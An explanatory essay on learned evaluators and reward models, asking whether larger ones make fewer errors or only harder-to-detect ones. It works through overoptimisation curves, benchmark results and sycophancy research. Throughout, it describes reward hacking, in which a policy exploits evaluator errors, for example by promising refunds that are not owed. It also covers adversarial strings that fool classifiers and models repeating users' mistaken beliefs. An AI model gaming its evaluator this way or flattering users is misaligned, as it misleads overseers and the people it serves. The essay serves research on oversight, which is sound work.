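# Do larger learned evaluators make fewer errors or only subtler ones?

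## What a learned evaluator is and how its errors can be measured

A learned evaluator is a model trained to give a verdict or a score on the output of another model or a person. Language model developers depend on evaluators because training requires more verdicts than people can supply. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on about 117,000 user instructions and sampled eight answers to each, so one pass through the instructions required more than 900,000 scores.

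The policy is the model that produces the answers. The gold standard is the source of verdicts that an experiment treats as correct, which can be people, checkable answers or a stronger model. An evaluator stands in for the gold standard and is sometimes wrong. A larger evaluator may not be safer, even though larger models do better than smaller ones at most tasks. The errors it still makes may be the ones that matter most, either because a policy can exploit them or because nobody notices them.

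Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days and has an automatic assistant. A customer writes that she bought shoes five weeks ago and wants to return them. The shop could use an evaluator in three places. In training, the assistant writes several replies, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. In selection, often called best-of-N, the assistant writes N drafts and the shop sends the one with the highest score. In monitoring, the evaluator checks each finished reply and holds back any that score too low.

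Suppose the evaluator overrates warm replies that promise a refund the shop does not owe. Under monitoring, it passes such a reply whenever the assistant happens to write one. Under selection, such a reply can beat the honest ones whenever it is among the N drafts. Under training, the assistant may learn to promise everyone a refund. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation, meaning that the policy's score rises while its quality by the gold standard falls.

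### Kinds of evaluator

A reward model gives a response a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer with a linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

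P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the average of −log P(the preferred answer wins). If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, the formula gives that answer an 88% chance of winning and the loss is about 0.13. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

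The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore shifts each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero before comparing models. People's choices are also noisy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) represents this noise by dividing the difference in true quality by a constant β, so the labels depend less on which answer is better as β increases.

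*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes another weakness of the labels. Each one records which answer won but not why. If the shop's raters preferred correct replies, and those replies also happened to be longer, a preference for length fits the labels just as well as a preference for correctness.

A judge is a language model that delivers its verdict in text. Some judges are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. Others are trained to write a judgment before stating a preference, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) classes these as generative reward models. A judge can score one answer at a time (Liu and colleagues used whole numbers from 0 to 9) or compare two. Comparison takes more computation in training, since eight answers make 28 possible pairs. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before the verdict, which also adds computation.

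A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives everyday examples, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a generated response is safe to display. A newer, related type of model, the "decision model", takes a question about a text and returns a probability for each permitted answer, with no written explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, as cheap replacements for LLM judges that mark work against a list of criteria (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026).

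All of these can judge a finished answer, whereas a process reward model scores the steps that lead to it. The kind that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls discriminative takes the problem and the solution so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. In the shoe example, the steps would be to find the purchase date, count the days, compare the count with the 30-day limit and reply. An assistant that counts 31 days instead of 35 still reaches the right reply, so an evaluator that checks only the outcome would pass it, but a process reward model could mark down the second step. In an early direct comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had both types pick the best of 500 solutions, and the process reward models picked better ones.

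### Error rate, severity and detectability

An evaluator's error rate is the share of cases, drawn from a stated source, on which its verdict is wrong. For a reward model, a case is usually a pair of answers, and the verdict is wrong when the model ranks them in the opposite order to the gold standard.

Errors in the gold standard affect any such figure. On one set of learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, human raters matched the rounded average of their fellow raters only 51% of the time, so a judge that misses the human label there may be doing no worse than a human rater. Many experiments avoid the cost of human labels by using a large model as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They note that this leaves out another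 source of error, the gap between the labels and what people want.

Severity is how much true quality is lost when a policy or an attacker exploits an error. Counting ranking errors does not measure severity, because preferring a slightly clumsy reply to a smooth one counts the same as preferring a reply that gives away another customer's address.

Detectability is the chance that a specified reviewer notices an error. It is easy to confuse with severity, because "subtle" can suggest "minor". OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes a coding error that is hard to see and potentially serious. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The solution checked whether the file's path began with those characters. That looks right, but the path of a file in "/safedir2" also passes the check, so the function can open files it should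 refuse.

Error rate and detectability combine in a simple product:

undetected error rate = error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses.

An evaluator's error rate can fall while its rate of undetected errors rises. Suppose a small evaluator errs on 10% of cases and its reviewer misses 20% of those errors. Then 2% of all cases contain an undetected error. Suppose a larger evaluator errs on only 5% of cases, but its errors are harder to spot and the reviewer misses 60% of them. Then 3% of all cases contain an undetected error.

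This effect is limited because the undetected rate can never exceed the error rate. If the reviewer was already missing more than half of the small evaluator's errors, then halving the error rate must reduce the undetected rate, however subtle the remaining errors become. The worry about subtle errors is therefore strongest where review currently works well. Expected damage is the undetected rate multiplied by the average severity of the errors the reviewer misses, which few experiments measure.

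When the reviewer is another model, its accuracy is a poor guide to how many of a judge's errors it will catch. If two judges each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, the two judges would both be wrong on about 2.9% of cases.

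### Who chooses the cases

An evaluator's error rate depends on which answers it compares. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a reward model's accuracy as the probability that it correctly orders a pair of answers drawn from a given distribution. Benchmarks use pairs collected in advance, but during training the reward model scores answers from the current policy. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the policy's answers differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

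The difference can be very large even when the policy has not learned to exploit the evaluator's errors. Suppose the shop's evaluator wildly overrates one reply in a thousand. A random check of 100 replies will most likely include no overrated replies, so the evaluator will look flawless. But if the assistant writes 1,000 drafts and the shop sends the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft is overrated, in which case the shop will send an overrated draft. The error rate therefore rises from 0.1% on random replies to 63% on the replies that customers receive.

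Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy of Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) to separate the possible failures. In the mildest case, the score is true quality plus random noise. If both follow a normal distribution and vary equally, an answer that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. Selecting high-scoring answers then still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Quality can fall if the policy produces answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the data, the evaluator may reward length far past the point where it helps. Quality can also fall if the policy actively manipulates the evaluator, which Gao and colleagues did not expect from the models they had in 2022.

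An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that an evaluator gets wrong. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) searched for short strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) that changed a classifier's label when added to the end of a text. A spam email with gibberish at the end is still spam, so the correct label stays the same. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct classifications that become wrong after the attack. Excluding the initial mistakes separates lack of robustness from lack of skill. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries, so a comparison between model sizes means little unless the effort is stated.

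### Competing claims about size

"Larger" usually refers to the number of parameters, but developers can also give an evaluator more preference data or more time to think. Evidence about one of these changes may not apply to the others. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data would be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. On that view, extra parameters make an evaluator more robust only as far as they make it more accurate.

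The optimistic claim that larger evaluators are harder to exploit rests mostly on work by Gao and colleagues, who fitted curves to how true quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a reward model. One coefficient governs the fall, and they interpret its decline in larger reward models as "smooth improvements in model robustness". They also warn that the pattern may not hold once policies can manipulate their evaluators. In *The Sweet Lesson*, a May 2025 post, Jesse Hoogland, director of the research organisation Timaeus, argued that solutions to AI safety should scale with computing power. A commenter offered reward models as an example, citing Gao and colleagues as evidence that larger ones trained on more data are less prone to reward hacking. That reading conflates the effects of size and data, since the experiments on size held the amount of data fixed. If the optimistic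 claim is right, larger evaluators should make fewer errors on a fixed set of comparisons, withstand more optimisation before true quality drops, and be fooled less often by an attacker using a fixed amount of effort. These predictions don't cover whether anyone would notice the remaining errors.

Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, hold that a larger model is not guaranteed to be more robust without training aimed at safety. They would expect accuracy on ordinary cases to be a poor guide to robustness, and attack success to fall unevenly with size until developers add adversarial training, which uses inputs built to fool the evaluator. Gao and colleagues studied policies under optimisation, not deliberate attacks, so the two positions conflict only if both kinds of pressure exploit the same weaknesses. The FAR.AI researchers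 suspect that these weaknesses overlap. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* describes a policy in training as a "student" that puts adversarial pressure on its "teacher", the reward model.

Another claim is that mistakes become harder to detect as models improve. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, "its mistakes become more subtle", and that the people who rate its answers find them harder to spot. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, agree and add that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar conclusion and extends it to judges. Most of this reasoning began with models that answer questions. Applying it to evaluators requires assuming that a stronger evaluator's wrong verdicts fall mainly on cases that its reviewers also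 find difficult. If they do, larger evaluators should make fewer errors, but people should miss a larger share of them, and a second model should help less than its accuracy suggests. The gold standard may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* points out that people struggle to find every bug in a codebase, and that models may then learn to produce work that only looks good to them.

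Some errors may become more common as evaluators get larger. The FAR.AI post mentions questions about popular misconceptions, which larger models have answered wrongly more often than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues' paper cites attacks that use examples in the prompt and often work better on larger models that accept longer prompts. If some errors do increase with size, the average error rate could conceal the categories in which they increase. Policies and attackers do not sample categories evenly, so an evaluator could improve on every fixed test and still do worse against an opponent that has found one of these categories.

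## Counting errors on fixed comparisons

The simplest way to find out whether a larger evaluator makes fewer errors is to count them. A researcher collects pairs of answers, records which answer in each pair is better by a chosen gold standard, and runs evaluators of several sizes on the same pairs.

The evaluators should also come from one model family and share their training data, because factors other than size affect the score. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared reward models built on different base models of roughly equal size. Some outscored those built on the usual default, Meta's Llama 3, by up to about 14%. Most of the gains from size described below are smaller than that, so a ranking that mixes families is weak evidence about the effect of size.

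### Three sources of correct verdicts

Human labels are the obvious standard for counting errors, but labellers disagree with one another. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, cite an agreement rate of 72.6% among the people who labelled answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. They add that labellers often rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness.

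Even random mistakes in the labels hide part of any improvement. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. An evaluator that is truly wrong on 10% of pairs will appear to be wrong on 18%, and one that is truly wrong on 5% will appear to be wrong on 14%. The second evaluator makes half as many errors, but its measured error rate is only about 22% lower.

Checkable answers avoid differences of opinion. A maths problem has a solution, and a short program can verify an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". But right and wrong answers may also differ in some irrelevant way. Wang and colleagues found this in MBPP-Plus, a set of coding problems with answers from four models. When both answers in a pair came from one of those models, Claude 3 Haiku, the shorter one was usually correct. Wang and colleagues dropped those pairs because an evaluator that merely preferred short answers would have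 looked like a good judge of code.

When a stronger model supplies the labels, a judge that repeats its mistakes is marked correct. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32B model on Reddit users' votes for short stories and used it as the gold standard for smaller judges. The 32B model agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. One of the 4B judges agreed with the 32B model on 83.2% of pairs, which measures imitation as much as literary judgement. All the judges came from the same model family as the gold standard, so they may also have shared its preferences.

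Incorrect reference labels can make a better model score worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. They point out that simple true/false questions with the labels swapped would almost certainly qualify, so they had contractors check a sample of every winning task.

The wording of the prompt around a pair also affects the error rate. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, asked reward models to rank morally acceptable actions above unacceptable ones. A 70B model got 39.4% right, worse than guessing. When the prompt stated what kind of action to prefer, the same model got 99.6% right.

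### WorldPM

WorldPM, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in May 2025, is a large test of how preference models improve with size and data. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on one pass through about 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Both replies in a pair answered the same question, and the one with more net votes counted as better. The team then tested the models on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources.

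Their main measure was the Bradley–Terry loss, which also depends on how confident the model is. Ranking a pair in the wrong order by 4 points instead of 2 nearly doubles the loss on that pair, so a model's loss can rise without it making more errors.

Three of the test sets contained planted flaws, such as factual errors or well-written answers that missed the question. On these, the loss of all three models fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data cut the loss by roughly the same proportion. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses policies exploit in reward models may come from too little training data. This goes beyond what they tested, because benchmark designers chose these flaws in advance and a policy in training may find others.

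Size made the clearest difference on the six sets with objectively correct answers, which covered maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The 1.5B model did not generalise to any of them. The 7B model improved slightly on two, but more training made it worse on harder ones, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72B model improved on all six.

The last three sets contained subjective preferences, from users of the voting site Chatbot Arena, from trained annotators and from GPT-4. More training data did not reduce the loss on any of them, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well.

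Wang and colleagues think that style explains much of this flat result. In the forum data, people preferred the longer reply somewhat more than half the time, and the models exaggerated this preference. Early in training, they were right on 82% of pairs in which the longer reply had won, but on only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had won. With more data and parameters, their verdicts depended less on length. If users of Chatbot Arena still reward length, a model that no longer does will disagree with them more often, so it can score lower even if it is a better evaluator.

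To check this, the team estimated how much length and formatting contributed to the labels and corrected the scores accordingly. The gap between corrected and uncorrected results widened with model size, as expected under their explanation. After the correction, the 72B model generally beat the 7B model, though it remained slightly behind on the GPT-4 labels. The correction barely changed results on the trained annotators' labels, so style cannot explain the flat trend there. The correction also did not explain why more training data failed to help, which the team leaves open.

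The team also fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on ordinary preference datasets and reported their accuracy, which gives a direct count of errors. With the largest dataset, about 800,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 70.3% at 7B to 79.3% at 72B on a set of knowledge questions, but only from 66.8% to 68.9% on Chatbot Arena votes.

On one test of harmlessness, the 72B model scored below the 7B model after the style correction in all six fine-tuning setups, which used three datasets, each with and without the forum training. One possible reason is that the forum-trained models became more cautious late in training about questions that only look dangerous, such as one about weapons in a video game. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about how cautious to be.

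### Other size comparisons

Other benchmarks also show overall gains despite losses in particular categories, which the overall score obscures. In the original *RewardBench* (2024), reward models built on Llama 2 improved steadily with size, while those built on Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 improved less consistently.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses harder questions and a different method of labelling answers in each domain. It used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions, and majority voting followed by manual checks for maths. For factuality, it used two language models to label each answer as accurate or not, and kept the answer only if both agreed. For "focus", it produced off-topic answers by rewriting the question slightly. In most domains the evaluator must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The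 "ties" domain has many correct answers (any colour of the rainbow, for example) and tests whether the evaluator ranks all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes from two starting points, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3, on the same combined preference data. The table gives their best model of each kind.

| Domain | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Tulu 8B | Tulu 70B |
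|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 81.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| Maths | 61.7 | 69.9 | 57.9 | 67.8 |
| Ties | 76.4 | 88.3 | 60.6 | 83.1 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| Focus | 90.7 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.1 | 68.2 | 72.2 |

The larger models do better on average, but with nearly nine times as many parameters, they close only about an eighth of the gap to a perfect score. Three domains improve in both columns and three get worse in both. The drop on precise instructions means little, since it amounts to three or four of that domain's 160 prompts. The drop in focus is harder to dismiss, since the larger Tulu model failed on about 55 more of the 495 prompts than the smaller one.

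This seems to conflict with WorldPM, where more data and parameters helped models reject polished but irrelevant answers. Training data probably explains part of the difference. The 8B Tulu model scored 71.3 on focus when Malik and colleagues trained it on one preference dataset and 93.7 when they trained it on another, a bigger difference than the one between model sizes in either pair. They also searched more widely for good training settings at 8B than at 70B, which may have lowered the larger models' scores.

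In most results from 2026, larger evaluators scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. *CodeScaler* (2026) used one recipe to build code reward models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters, and their accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench was 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1%. The largest model made about a quarter fewer errors than the smallest. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) tested how well untrained judges could tell whether search agents' answers fit evidence from several sources. Qwen3 models scored 0.383 at 4B, 0.423 at 8B and 0.523 at 32B, and OpenAI's open models scored 0.494 at 20B and 0.596 at 120B. Across families, the number of parameters did not predict the ranking.

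The gains from larger evaluators can also level off. *SoliReward* (2025) trained evaluators of generated video and found that increasing their size from 1B to 8B parameters raised accuracy on unfamiliar videos by up to 5 points. Increasing it from 8B to 14B added little and narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad videos, possibly because the larger model had begun to overfit a limited dataset.

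Training an evaluator for its task can matter more than its size. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether evaluators can adapt to different people's preferences. A general-purpose Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, 3 points more than a 7B judge. An 8B reward model trained for the task reached 70.0%. It also scored 58% on the benchmark's measure of consistency, compared with 16% for the 235B model.

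### Learning the labellers' mistakes

All these comparisons assume that an evaluator which agrees more often with the gold standard is better. This assumption fails when the labels contain a systematic mistake and the evaluator learns it.

In the online shop example, suppose some customers write that they have 90 days to return their shoes. One reply agrees, and another corrects them to 30 days. The shop's raters like agreeable replies and choose the first 60% of the time. Training moves the evaluator's predicted probability towards the frequency in the labels, so an evaluator that fits the labels perfectly scores the agreeable reply about 0.4 points higher. It therefore ranks the wrong reply first on all of these pairs, while the raters did so on only 60% of them.

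Random mistakes have the opposite effect. If the raters choose the worse reply 40% of the time for no consistent reason, the same evaluator puts the better reply first every time. Given enough data, a larger evaluator should therefore be good at both averaging out noise and learning a shared bias. A small evaluator that cannot tell when a customer is mistaken may miss the pattern and do better on these pairs by accident. On a test that uses the same raters' labels, the larger evaluator's bias would look like skill.

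Ramé and colleagues note, however, that reward models can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. They reduced this memorisation by averaging the parameters of several reward models trained on the same data.

WorldPM shows that learning the labels more exactly can also reduce a bias. Its models relied on length more than the forum voters did, but the larger models' reliance was closer to the voters'. Length is easy to detect, so even a weak model can overuse it. Agreement with a customer's false belief is harder to detect, because the model must detect both the belief and the error. A larger model might therefore start with too little of this bias and learn more of it.

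*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger language models more often repeat a user's stated opinion, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. This happened even in models that had not been trained on human preferences, so preference labels cannot be the only cause. Because developers build reward models from pretrained language models, an evaluator could inherit some sycophancy before it is trained on any preference labels.

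Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. When they used the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of several answers, it chose more sycophantic answers than a version set up to avoid sycophancy did. They also predicted people's choices from 23 features of the answers, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and were right 71.3% of the time. A 52B preference model reached about 72% on the same kind of data. It was barely more accurate than the predictions from 23 features, either because the remaining choices were mostly noise or because the large model had learned little beyond those features.

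Later work suggests that the labels do favor agreeable answers, but by different amounts in different datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three human preference datasets endorsed the user's claim. The share of pairs in which annotators preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

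Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The cases where the user was wrong are more worrying. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred to see the user corrected. The instructions and the choice of annotators therefore seem to matter a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model trained on a dataset full of correct claims can learn to link agreement with reward in general, even if the labellers made no mistakes.

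A prompted judge can get the same bias from its instructions. In the same study, a 3B policy trained on rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that de-emphasised those values.

Researchers still disagree about how much the labels are to blame for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes mathematically how labellers' bias passes through a learned reward into the policy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), as its title suggests, disagrees, and traces sycophancy from the pretrained model through later stages of training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that trends with size depend on the setting, and that model family and preference data may confound them. The evidence that larger evaluators learn labellers' bias more exactly is indirect. Sharma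 and colleagues studied one assistant's preference model, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured bias in the labels, so neither study shows how the bias changes as an evaluator grows.

### What a fixed test cannot show

A reward model's score on fixed pairs predicts how well it chooses among answers better than it predicts how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to various questions. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose. The team then trained policies with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest scorers produced poor policies because they came from a different base model than the policy. Raychev and colleagues found that the type of judge that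 was more accurate on fixed pairs often trained the worse policy.

The choice of cases can also hide the errors that matter most for larger evaluators. Malik and colleagues discarded answers on which their two factuality judges disagreed. This made the labels more reliable but probably also removed many of the hardest cases, where a strong evaluator's remaining errors are likely to be concentrated. An error count also doesn't show whether a human reviewer would notice an error or a second model would repeat it.

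Rare errors are easy to miss too. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, which is a lot for a benchmark with so much manual checking. If an evaluator got every one right, its true error rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.16%, at 95% confidence. That is higher than the 0.1% rate that spoiled most of the shop's selections from 1,000 drafts.

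## Measuring how errors grow when a policy is optimised against the evaluator

Fixed comparisons can miss errors that a policy learns to exploit. To measure these errors, researchers optimise a policy against the evaluator and check the policy's true quality along the way. Each check takes many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead of people. Several later teams adopted the same design.

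### The experiment

All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and the 6B gold model was InstructGPT's reward model. A 1.2B policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one. The team used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons to train the smaller reward models (3M to 3B) and kept the rest as a test set. They left out two even smaller reward models because these did little better than guessing.

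The team then optimised the 1.2B policy against each reward model, using best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and reinforcement learning, which updates them. With both methods, the reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

In one example, a 12M reward model chose among drafts answering the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 drafts it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored far above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

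### How far the policy has moved

To compare evaluators fairly, Gao and colleagues used KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) to measure how hard they had optimised the policy. KL distance measures how far the optimised policy's answers have moved from the starting policy's. It equals the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. In the online shop example, the evaluator overrated one reply in a thousand. An assistant that wrote only those replies, in the same proportions as before, would make each of them 1,000 times more likely, so its KL distance would be log 1,000, or about 6.9.

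For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of drafts:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, assume no ties and let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·u^(n−1), which favours high values. This density is also the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the starting policy, so the KL distance is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over best-of-n answers. The average of log u over those answers is −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

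This formula does not depend on the evaluator. Best-of-1,000 has a KL distance of about 5.9 whether the reward model has 3 million parameters or 3 billion, so two evaluators can be compared fairly at the same n.

Gao and colleagues plotted quality against d, the square root of KL distance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already found that scores rise roughly linearly with d. They attribute this to the fact that a small change to a policy alters its average score in proportion to the change, but its KL distance in proportion to the square of the change. Aouad and colleagues later proved a related limit. If true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at KL distance K can be at most σ√(2K) better on average than the starting policy, however good its evaluator.

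### The two curves and their peaks

Two formulas fit the gold scores well. With R as the gain in gold score over the starting policy,

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In both, α drives the rise and β drives the fall. The peak is where the slope of the curve reaches zero.

For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is zero again, and the chosen answers are no better than random drafts. (One caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

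For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at β·e^(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

The table shows two invented evaluators under the best-of-n formula. Both have α = 1, and the second has half the β of the first.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 4 |
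| KL distance at the peak | 4 | 16 |
| Drafts needed to reach the peak | about 147 | about 24 million |
| Gain at the peak | 1 | 2 |
| Gain with 147 drafts | 1 | 1.5 |
| Gain with 24 million drafts | 0 | 2 |

Halving β doubles the height of the peak, but reaching the new peak takes about 160,000 times as many drafts. At 147 drafts, the second evaluator's advantage is only half a point. A developer who optimises lightly therefore gains less from a robust evaluator than the peaks suggest, but heavy optimisation against a fragile evaluator could erase all the gains.

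Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000, a KL distance of about 10. The 24 million drafts in the example are far outside that range.

The reinforcement learning formula is even more sensitive to β. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d ≈ 2.7 to d ≈ 20 and raises the gain at the peak from about 1.4 to about 5. The formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

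For both methods, β fell smoothly as the reward models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed, so a single value worked for every size. More optimisation eventually lowered the gold score, but with larger reward models the score peaked higher and later.

KL distances are comparable only within one optimisation method. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL distance than best-of-n did to reach the same quality, but it achieved a higher peak gold score. Developers often add a penalty for KL distance to keep a policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve true quality at a given KL distance. The team warns that this result may depend on its training settings.

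### Why quality falls

Gao and colleagues interpret the curves with their taxonomy of Goodhart effects. The mildest case, in which the score is true quality plus noise, is called regressional Goodhart. If both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

average quality + (s − average score) × V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of true quality and N is the variance of the noise. The fraction V/(V + N) is always positive, so noise of this kind cannot make expected quality fall as the score rises.

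Extremal Goodhart occurs when the policy's answers become unlike the training data. Causal Goodhart occurs when the evaluator rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.

The reward models' own scores rose roughly in proportion to d. The team interprets the gap between the slope of that rise and α as regressional Goodhart, and β as mostly extremal Goodhart. They treat the fall in β as growing robustness because, on this reading, a lower β means that what the reward model learned stays valid further from its training data.

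This interpretation is plausible, but the curves alone cannot confirm it, because several mechanisms could make quality fall in the same way. One is noise that does not follow a normal distribution, particularly if it includes rare, enormous errors. Larger reward models may also have resembled the gold model more closely, since all of them came from the same family. Part of the fall in β would then reflect shared preferences instead of better judgement.

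### Size, data and loss

Gao and colleagues hypothesised that reward models with equal loss are equally robust, whatever their size. To test this, they trained reward models with many combinations of size and data, and compared each model's loss with the gold score of the answers it picked from 1,000 drafts. They describe the results as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

The evidence is weak partly because it comes from one level of optimisation, and evaluators that perform equally well at that level can perform differently under more optimisation. Under the best-of-n formula, an evaluator with α = 1 and β = 0.25 and another with α = 0.75 and β = 0.125 both produce a gain of 1 at d = 2. At d = 4, the first produces no gain, while the second still produces a gain of 1.

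More data also made reward models more robust, though α and β changed less regularly with data than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons reduced the loss more than repeating old ones. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons.

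Bai and colleagues estimated that, on Anthropic's helpfulness data, increasing the number of comparisons by a given factor raised accuracy about twice as much as increasing the number of parameters by the same factor. If loss does determine robustness, a developer may do better to buy more labels than to train a larger evaluator, depending on the cost of each.

Aouad and colleagues put a theoretical limit on how much optimisation a dataset can support. With M comparisons, the average gain is at most

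σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are suitable for a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this ceiling and may lead to overoptimisation. The ceiling rises slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

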